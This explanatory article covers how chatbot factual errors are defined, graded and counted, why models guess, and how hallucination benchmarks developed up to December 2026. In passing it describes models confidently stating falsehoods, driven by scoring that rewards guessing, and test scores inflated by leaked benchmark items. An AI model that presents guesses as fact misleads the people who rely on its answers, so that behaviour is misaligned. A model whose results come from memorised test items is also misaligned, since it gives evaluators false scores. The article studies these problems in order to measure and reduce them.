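# Factual errors in chatbot explanations and diagrams: how they are measured and whether they are declining

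## What counts as an error, and how an error rate is calculated

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can explain photosynthesis, work through a proof or draw a labelled diagram of the heart. Some of what they produce is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the true ones. Companies and academic groups have tried to count these errors for several years, and the companies generally report that each new model makes fewer. Those reports are hard to compare because an error rate depends on what the researchers counted as an error and what they divided that count by, so the same answers can give a rate of 14% or 93%.

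A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) describes how the software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating until the answer ends. The probabilities come from training on huge amounts of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this writing has no labels marking statements as true or false, so training captures which continuations are likely. On well-documented subjects, a likely continuation is usually also true. Later training and web search make true answers more likely but don't guarantee them. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, calls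 these systems "plausibility engines".

### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's narrower original meaning to machine translation research around 2019, where a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used the word for any passage the input document did not support, even if the passage was true. As language models became more capable, the word spread to false statements about the world in general.

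Whether an answer counts as an error depends on which of two standards is used. Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a document supplied by the user or the software, whether or not that document is right. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. If it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the answer is factual but not faithful. The reverse case matters more for teaching, because a chatbot that accurately summarises an outdated textbook chapter is faithful, yet the pupil still learns something false. On this view, every test depends on a "reference world" (the facts against which graders check an answer) and a rule for which source to follow when two conflict, though test designers often state neither.

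*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower definition, reserving "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input and treating factual error as a separate problem. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might name Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 the right answer was Paris, so this is a factual error, but it isn't a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. The two problems need different fixes. Newer information would correct the Tokyo answer, whereas a model that gives a glowing description of a bookstore that never existed (another of the paper's examples) needs to abstain more often. But outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, and the Tokyo answer misleads the reader whether or not it counts as a hallucination.

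Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead define a hallucination as a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. They put responses such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe" in a separate category. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 favoured separating hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work.

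Researchers also disagree about the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that a patient produces with no intent to deceive. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already acknowledged that "hallucination" may lead people to think of the model as human. But "confabulation" has since been given two nearly opposite meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, so asking the same question again may produce the right answer. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that survives every rephrasing they try, and they call an error that rephrasing can fix a "semantic illusion".

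Below, "hallucination" has its common, broad meaning: a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source the model was given. This includes outdated answers and algebra mistakes, but not abstentions, which are replies that decline to answer or say "I don't know". The definition also excludes omissions. An explanation of vaccination that never mentions booster doses may mislead without containing a false sentence, so a count of false statements would miss it.

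### What goes into a rate

The choice of questions can affect an error rate more than any other factor. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) studied wrong answers, but the questions its researchers wrote yielded at most one usable error. They switched to SimpleQA, a public set of short, hard factual questions, and 128 of 600 responses then contained a wrong fact with at least one further claim built on it. Neither result measures how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use. Test designers often choose hard questions because a question that every model gets right cannot separate one model from another. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) did this in *AA-Omniscience* for the 6,000-question test of the firm Artificial Analysis.

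An error rate also depends on whether the model can search the web. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without search or other tools. With search on, the software fetches pages and adds them to the model's input, so the result depends on the model's recall, the quality of the pages and how faithfully the answer follows them. Axios reports that supplying documents has raised accuracy, though not to 100%. A closed-book rate is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a product that searches by default, and testing with search on reveals little about what the model can recall unaided.

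For anything longer than a one-line answer, graders must also choose a unit to count. They can split the text into single claims and report the share that are false (the claim-level error rate), or report the share of answers that contain at least one false claim (the response-level error rate). OpenAI has published both for its tests on user conversations. For diagrams, the unit may be a yes-or-no requirement on a checklist. Splitting text into claims requires judgement, as Liu and colleagues note. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains at least three claims.

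The same claims can give different error rates, depending on how they are averaged. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) calculates the share of faulty claims in each answer and reports the mean of those shares. The other method is to pool the claims from all the answers. If one answer makes 2 claims, 1 of them false, and another makes 18 claims, all true, the mean of the shares is 25%, while pooling gives 1 in 20, or 5%.

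A plain count also gives a small slip the same weight as a fabrication. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorts 59 expert-confirmed errors by type. Wrong numeric thresholds made up 42%, and fabricated attributions, which the study rates as the most clinically dangerous type, made up 10%.

### Who grades

The grader is the person or model that decides whether an answer or claim is correct. It is now usually another language model, which works well for short answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two different grading models agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently labelled 400 short answers, and the model grader agreed with each of them about as closely as they agreed with each other. On a chance-corrected scale where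 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, and the two people scored 0.95 with each other.

Long answers are harder to check for errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three people and three automatic checkers assessed the same 786 claims from machine-written biographies. The automatic checkers agreed with the human majority 70%, 84% and 89% of the time. The least accurate of them compared each claim with a single Wikipedia page, so it rejected true claims that the page didn't mention. Such mistakes can inflate an error count. In the cardiology study, the automatic checker flagged 606 instances, of which 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's own mistakes. The other 87 reflected differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines.

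As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the errors a checker reports. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches all 20 but also flags 3% of the true ones, it reports about 49 errors. If a new model makes only 10 false claims in 1,000, the same checker reports about 40, so the reported error rate falls by about a fifth even though the real rate has halved.

Human labels are also imperfect. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two models agreed with each other and disagreed with the human label on roughly 9% of examples, and the models' measured accuracy rose after adjudicators reviewed the conflicts. Adding more model graders doesn't help much if nobody checks them against experts. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues had five models score the same coaching answers for dental hygiene students,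 and one model raised hallucination flags that none of the others corroborated. The researchers warn that model judges can also agree and all be wrong, for instance if they share a bias.

### Three models, one test

Abstentions cause the most confusion in published rates. In an invented example, three models are asked the same 100 questions. The older model gets 70 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 5. Its successor gets 85 right and 14 wrong, and abstains on 1. A cautious model gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

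| Measure | Older model | Successor | Cautious model | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct ÷ all questions | 70% | 85% | 50% | Successor |
| Incorrect rate: wrong ÷ all questions | 25% | 14% | 10% | Cautious |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 26% (25/95) | 14% (14/99) | 17% (10/60) | Successor |
| AA hallucination rate: wrong ÷ all not correct | 83% (25/30) | 93% (14/15) | 20% (10/50) | Cautious |
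| Net score: correct minus wrong, per 100 | 45 | 71 | 40 | Successor |

The incorrect rate falls from 25% for the older model to 14% for its successor, while the AA hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis publishes, rises from 83% to 93%. Jackson and colleagues write the AA rate as i/(p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. Neither model gave partially correct answers, so the AA rate here equals the incorrect rate divided by one minus the accuracy. It rises because wrong answers fell by 44%, while wrong answers and abstentions together fell by 50%, from 30% to 15% of all questions.

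Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Someone who asks the successor these 100 questions gets 14 false answers, compared with 25 from the older model. The 93% is more useful to someone who suspects that the model can't answer a question, because the successor almost never abstains in that case. The cautious model does best on both measures but is the least useful of the three, because it leaves 40 questions unanswered. A model that abstained on every question would have an incorrect rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which Jackson and colleagues concede would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Reports should therefore give accuracy alongside the incorrect rate.

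OpenAI's page gives a real example with the same structure. On SimpleQA, the model gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but its incorrect rate was 49 points higher. The AA formula gives 33% for the newer model and 99% for the older one. Both error measures are lower for the newer model here because its gain came from abstaining more often, and hardly at all from greater knowledge.

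Sources calculate hallucination rates differently. OpenAI and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) use "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers divided by all questions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI memory systems in healthcare, divides confident wrong answers by all answers that were not correct, much as Artificial Analysis does. One press report could therefore say that the successor in the table "hallucinates 14% of the time" and another that it "hallucinates 93% of the time", and both could cite a proper source.

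### From false claims to flawed answers

A low claim-level rate is compatible with mistakes in a large share of long answers. If an answer makes n claims and each is false with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that all of them are true is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 30, this comes to 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Thirty claims is not many, since the GPT-4o biographies that Zhao and colleagues tested for knock-on errors contained about twice that number. Halving p to 1% lowers the result to 26%. But if the new model also writes answers twice as long, with sixty claims at 1% each, the result is 45% again. A company could then truthfully report half as many errors per claim even though the same share of answers contained a mistake.

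Real errors are not independent. A model that has little training text on an obscure chemist will get several things about that chemist wrong in the same answer. One mistake can also lead to others, because the model continues from its own earlier text. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested chatbots on questions about a set of documents, found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers and noted that they tended to cluster.

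The strength of the knock-on effect is unsettled. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much likelier a claim is to be unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported too. In a family of small open models, the ratio rose with size, from 1.08 to 1.71. For the largest model, the chance was roughly 50% after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one. To allow for hard topics, Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which probably removes some but not all of the topic effect. Zhao and colleagues found a much weaker effect in GPT-4o, a far more capable system. The correlation between one claim's error and the next was about 0.1, and beyond the next claim it was close to zero. When they planted an error in the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue, the later sentences were no less accurate (91.2%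 of claims supported, against 90.8% without the planted error). So for larger chatbots, at least as of 2024, the subject probably explains more of the clustering than the knock-on effect does.

When errors cluster, the formula, applied to an average claim-level error rate, should give something close to an upper limit on the share of flawed answers. If 100 answers of 30 claims each contain 60 false claims, the claim-level rate is 2%. Scattered at random, those false claims would affect about 45 answers. In groups of four, with each group in a different answer, they would affect only 15. Knock-on errors cluster by definition, because they occur in answers that already contain an error. Clustering also means that a reader who finds one error in an answer has more reason to doubt the rest of it. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of correct items, but warns of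 the opposite effect, that clustered errors can make flawless outputs rarer than the formula predicts.

The probability p also changes with the length of the answer. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. They attribute the drop to the model using its best-supported facts first and then running out of them. A claim-level error rate measured on short answers will therefore be too low for a model that people use for long ones.

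### Comparing one generation with the next

Testing whether a new model makes fewer errors than an old one requires running both on the same questions, with the same grader and settings. Published comparisons often don't do this. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience test. Most models score lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, although the models did not change. Comparing an old model's score on the previous version with a new model's score on v1.1 would therefore understate the progress.

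Results also depend on the test settings. Search has the largest effect, but the wording of the instructions matters too. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident. Without that instruction, the same model would probably abstain less often and give more wrong answers. The amount of computation allowed per answer also affects results. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 with net scores of 64, 65 and 67 at three levels of effort.

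The remaining condition is that the test questions have not leaked into the training data. A model trained on the questions and their answers can recite them, which makes its score a poor guide to how it handles other questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models before the training that turns them into chatbots) on 20 benchmarks. Each model received some solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other test questions and their answers word for word, although none of that text was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of one set of science questions this way. When every leaked item was marked wrong, its average over the 20 tests dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and it fell from first of the four models to last.

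That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. The leakage was also uneven. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points, and on TriviaQA, the benchmark closest to pure factual recall, none of the four models reproduced more than 0.3% of the items. These figures are a lower bound on exposure, because a model can benefit from having seen a question without reproducing it exactly.

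Leakage makes trends especially hard to measure. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained dozens of models on data containing varying numbers of copies of a test. Scores rose with the number of copies, and larger models gained more from the same number. If a newer model is also larger, part of its apparent improvement may come from memorizing more of the test.

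One defence is to keep some questions private. Artificial Analysis does this, and across 86 models in October 2026, the average net scores on its public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, which suggests that publication has not inflated the results so far. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards agency also has a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen.

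Another defence is to write new questions for every run, as Bang and colleagues do. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also does this, using software that draws random subjects from a database of facts. Because two models then answer different questions, *KGHaluBench* estimates how hard each question is and adjusts the accuracy for it, while Bang and colleagues aim for scores that vary little from one version of the test to the next. A difference of a point or two between an old model and a new one may still reflect which of them got the easier questions.

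## Theory: why models guess, and what that predicts about progress

A chatbot could avoid many errors by saying "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. The fullest theory of why models guess instead comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They argue that learning to imitate text produces some false statements even if the text contains none, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing. OpenAI published the theory in September 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

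### From judging statements to writing them

The argument starts with base models, which have had no chatbot training yet. It relates writing text to an easier task called "Is-It-Valid". Imagine an exam in which half the items are valid texts from the source of the training data, the other half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. A language model can do this because it assigns a probability to every possible text. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and reject it otherwise. The model's error rate as a writer then has a lower bound:

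error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the exam) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and those texts' share of the training source.

The proof treats the two kinds of exam mistake separately. If the rule accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, so it will write the falsehood at least that often. Rejecting true texts can also imply errors. Suppose the rejected texts make up 30% of the training source and δ is zero. The model must then put 30% of its probability on texts at or below the cut-off. True texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to errors.

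Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and every birthday question in the data is answered with a date, no method can beat chance on the exam, so the exam error rate is 50%. Each person has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is 2/364. With δ at zero, the model must be wrong at least 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.7% for picking dates at random.

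The theorem assumes error-free training text, which favours the model, since real text contains mistakes that it may copy. The bound is also informative only if δ is small. OpenAI argues that δ should be small in a base model. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve its fit to the data, so training should remove the mismatch. Later training can bring the mismatch back. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs and penalises others), but less closely afterwards. The bound therefore applies to base models and doesn't directly limit a finished chatbot.

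### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, the theory predicts a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which left out questions and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that version was anything the training source could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer version defines errors separately.

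The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the entries in a large sample occur only once, then roughly a fifth of further draws will be items missing from the sample. The model has no information about those items. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the unseen answers as if they were drawn only after training has finished. The model's training is the same either way, but the later draw makes it clear why no training method could predict those answers.

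The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is weaker than the 20% example suggests:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for a hundred million examples, but only about 8% for one million. The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and independent of one another, that each fact has only one wording, and that people ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. OpenAI concedes that this last assumption is unrealistic, but expects even more errors when it does not hold.

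Kalai and colleagues report that a separate empirical study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely corroborates the link between one-off facts and hallucination. But the bound is only a minimum, and it explains little about invented references, a prominent kind of hallucination. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so few references should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Letter counting is a similar case. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and reliably got 1.

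A model can also fail to use facts that it has. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described two similar scientists in terms that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Eight model configurations without search chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 questions. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts on their own. The researchers' explanation is that common associations in training data, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, override the details of the question. Their mathematical model can't settle whether this is right, because it assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates. However, the experiment shows that filling gaps in knowledge wouldn't remove every error.

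### Why scoring rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, and it does reduce hallucination. OpenAI attributes the remaining guesses to the fact that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so guessing can never lower the score. A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing hallucinations.

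Developers choose models partly by their benchmark scores, so the pressure to guess is plausible, but the argument doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from it.

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability q of being right can then expect to score

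q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. Setting t to zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. The new proposal is to state them within the benchmarks that developers already care about, so that a model can take the penalty into account when deciding whether to guess.

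Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of scoring on four models, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. For GPT-5, this check lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. But the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. When the questions included the scoring rule, the check improved the results of all four models at every penalty for wrong answers. At zero penalty, though, the researchers used a version of the check that picked the better answer and never abstained.

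Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely specify how confident an answer should be.

### The same knowledge with fewer errors

OpenAI's main illustration compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, the two models from the previous section. Their accuracy on SimpleQA was nearly equal, but o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. For the *Nature* version, which calls the newer model GPT-5-mini, the researchers ran both models again, first with the standard question and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

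| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, standard | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, standard | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models had to guess, almost all of the difference in wrong answers disappeared. GPT-5-mini got slightly more questions right than o4-mini, but its low rate of wrong answers came almost entirely from abstaining. It mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The instruction to guess added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so only about one in ten of the extra guesses was correct. By comparison, 43% of the answers it gave when free to abstain were correct.

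Models seem to have some of the information they need to decide whether to answer or abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities it assigned to its answers strongly predicted whether it was right. The probabilities also predicted when it would abstain, even though the researchers hadn't set a confidence threshold.

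Teaching one model to follow different thresholds has been harder. An earlier method left models equally willing to answer no matter what confidence target the user stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a training step that compares several answers to the same question and divides their scores by the spread of those scores. If a group contains only two outcomes, such as wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels out the size of the penalty for wrong answers, so the model gets little signal that a higher target calls for more caution. The paper's method removes the division and limits how large the penalty can grow.

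With these changes, as the target rose from 10% to 90%, a small open model's average abstentions across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the highest target. Multiplying these averages suggests that wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from roughly 55% to 41%.

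### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Several papers prove that hallucination is inevitable, which may seem to conflict with the idea that abstention can remove errors. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof lists all the models in some class, one per row, with every possible question along the top. It then defines a set of "correct" answers that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. A variation makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions, and the result extends to any model that a computer can run, whatever its design or training data.

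In their proof, Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the single correct output as a hallucination, and they choose the correct outputs so that the model gets some wrong. The proof therefore shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but it doesn't show that a model must say false things about ours. Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The number of steps this takes grows exponentially with n, so a model whose computing time grows more slowly must fail for some n.

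A model can avoid part of this conclusion by abstaining. OpenAI describes a program that answers from a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never states a falsehood. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that one that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. The two claims are compatible, because the calculator would be wrong in a world where 3 + 8 is not 11 but is right in ours. The program's main weakness in practice is that it can answer few questions.

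The proof also assumes that the model learns about the world only from training examples, so Xu and colleagues say that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to an outside source such as a database. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, also prove that hallucination is inevitable, but they describe "escape routes", one of which involves retrieving information. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that inevitable errors can still be very rare. For example, a model could make mistakes about infinitely many numbers with more than a billion digits, but a pupil is unlikely to ask about any of them. The inevitability proofs rule out a model that answers everything correctly, but they don't set a useful minimum error rate for a chatbot in ordinary use.

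### What the theory predicts about progress

Accuracy, the incorrect rate and the abstention rate add up to 100% if no answers are partly correct, so any fall in the incorrect rate equals the rise in accuracy plus the rise in abstentions. Between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, under the standard instruction, the incorrect rate fell by 56.0 points, abstentions rose by 60.6 and accuracy fell by 4.6. Another new model could achieve the same fall by answering more questions correctly and abstaining no more often, so the incorrect rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a model improved its accuracy or abstained more.

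There is no reason to expect a model's knowledge and its ability to abstain to improve together. More training data and better search can fill gaps in knowledge, but some questions have no available answer, and accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when a search fails. Abstaining well doesn't necessarily require a larger model. In an example from OpenAI, a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. A model that has learned more may therefore face more borderline cases.

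The theory also predicts that errors are more likely to remain in details that few sources mention, such as the date of a minor experiment or the birthplace of an obscure chemist. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because the training data repeat them so often. The central facts of school subjects are also repeated often, so an explanation of photosynthesis should be mostly correct in outline.

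## Short factual questions answered from memory

Closed-book tests mostly cover obscure details, where errors should last longest according to the theory. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number, and the grader only has to compare the reply with a reference answer. By early 2026 Jackson and colleagues had tested more than 200 model configurations on the same 6,000 questions.

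Many chatbots can now look facts up, but they still need some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in this field means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A model that hasn't learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve the wrong pages.

### SimpleQA and PersonQA

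In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, the source of several results in the previous two sections. People wrote its questions, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this makes such a test slow to extend or refresh. SimpleQA's designers had already suggested a score that penalises wrong answers, but they mainly used the share of attempted questions answered correctly and a score combining that share with overall accuracy.

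PersonQA is an in-house OpenAI test about public figures. In April 2025 the company reported that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated on 33% and 48% of the questions, compared with 16% for o1, an older reasoning model. OpenAI attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims as well as more false ones.

An outside test later put the three models in the same order. In the early 2026 results from Jackson and colleagues, o1 answered 45% of questions wrongly and 35% correctly, compared with 54% and 38% for o3 and 60% and 25% for o4-mini. So o3 gave slightly more correct answers than o1 but many more wrong ones, while o4-mini did worse on both measures. The rise in April 2025 was therefore not limited to PersonQA. On the same questions, the error rate then fell to 49% for GPT-5 and 32% for GPT-5.1, before rising to 45% for GPT-5.2.

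### How AA-Omniscience is built

Those later figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. It now has the fullest public record of closed-book errors. Its first version (v1) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains because they account for 44% of US wages and because people who work in them already use language models heavily. The benchmark covers school subjects only where they overlap with professional knowledge.

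Software built on GPT-5 wrote each question from a fact in an authoritative publication, then revised or discarded questions that failed certain checks. Every question had to have one short answer and make sense to someone who had never seen the source. For example, the software changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because many cases fit the original wording. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

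The questions also had to be so hard that only an expert in the field would know the answer. To ensure this, the researchers tested them on models from many leading companies and used the results to set the difficulty, so the low scores at launch were partly due to the design. Out-of-date training data explains few of the errors, since fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025.

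GPT-5 wrote the questions, which could favour models from its own family if they interpret its wording more accurately. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that all the questions are in English and many sources come from the US and the UK.

### Grading and scoring

The researchers instruct each model to answer only if it is confident and to give just the answer, with no explanation. In v1 the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than three other models the researchers tried. The grader sorts replies into four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention.

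Some of the grading rules are odd. Under the grader's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. An answer of 1.75 metres is also correct for a person whose height is 1.73. These rules apply to every model, so they probably have little effect on the rankings. The treatment of hedged replies matters more. In one worked example, the model says it is not aware of who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, one of whom is the right one. The grader must count this as an abstention, so a model can lower its error count by expressing doubt, even if it then guesses.

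The headline measure is the net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c is the number of correct answers, i incorrect, p partially correct and a abstentions. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, a model raises its score on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues consider halving the penalty in a future version. A model that got half the questions right and half wrong would then score 25 instead of 0, and guessing would raise its average score whenever its chance of being right was above one in three.

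The net score, the accuracy and the AA hallucination rate are linked, so any two of them give the third. They also give the incorrect rate, which Artificial Analysis doesn't headline but which is the closest to what a user experiences:

incorrect rate = accuracy − net score/100 = (1 − accuracy) × AA hallucination rate

The incorrect rates below come from this formula. Where the published figures are whole numbers, the results are approximate.

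### The record from November 2025 to December 2026

When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered more questions correctly (39% each, compared with 36% for Claude), but they guessed more often when they lacked the answer. Within days Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models scored above zero.

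| Date and test version | Model with the highest net score | Net score | Accuracy | Incorrect rate | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch (v1) | Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Later in November 2025 (v1) | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | 41% | 88% |
| Early 2026 (v1) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| August 2026 (v1) | Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | 22% | about 63% |
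| December 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |

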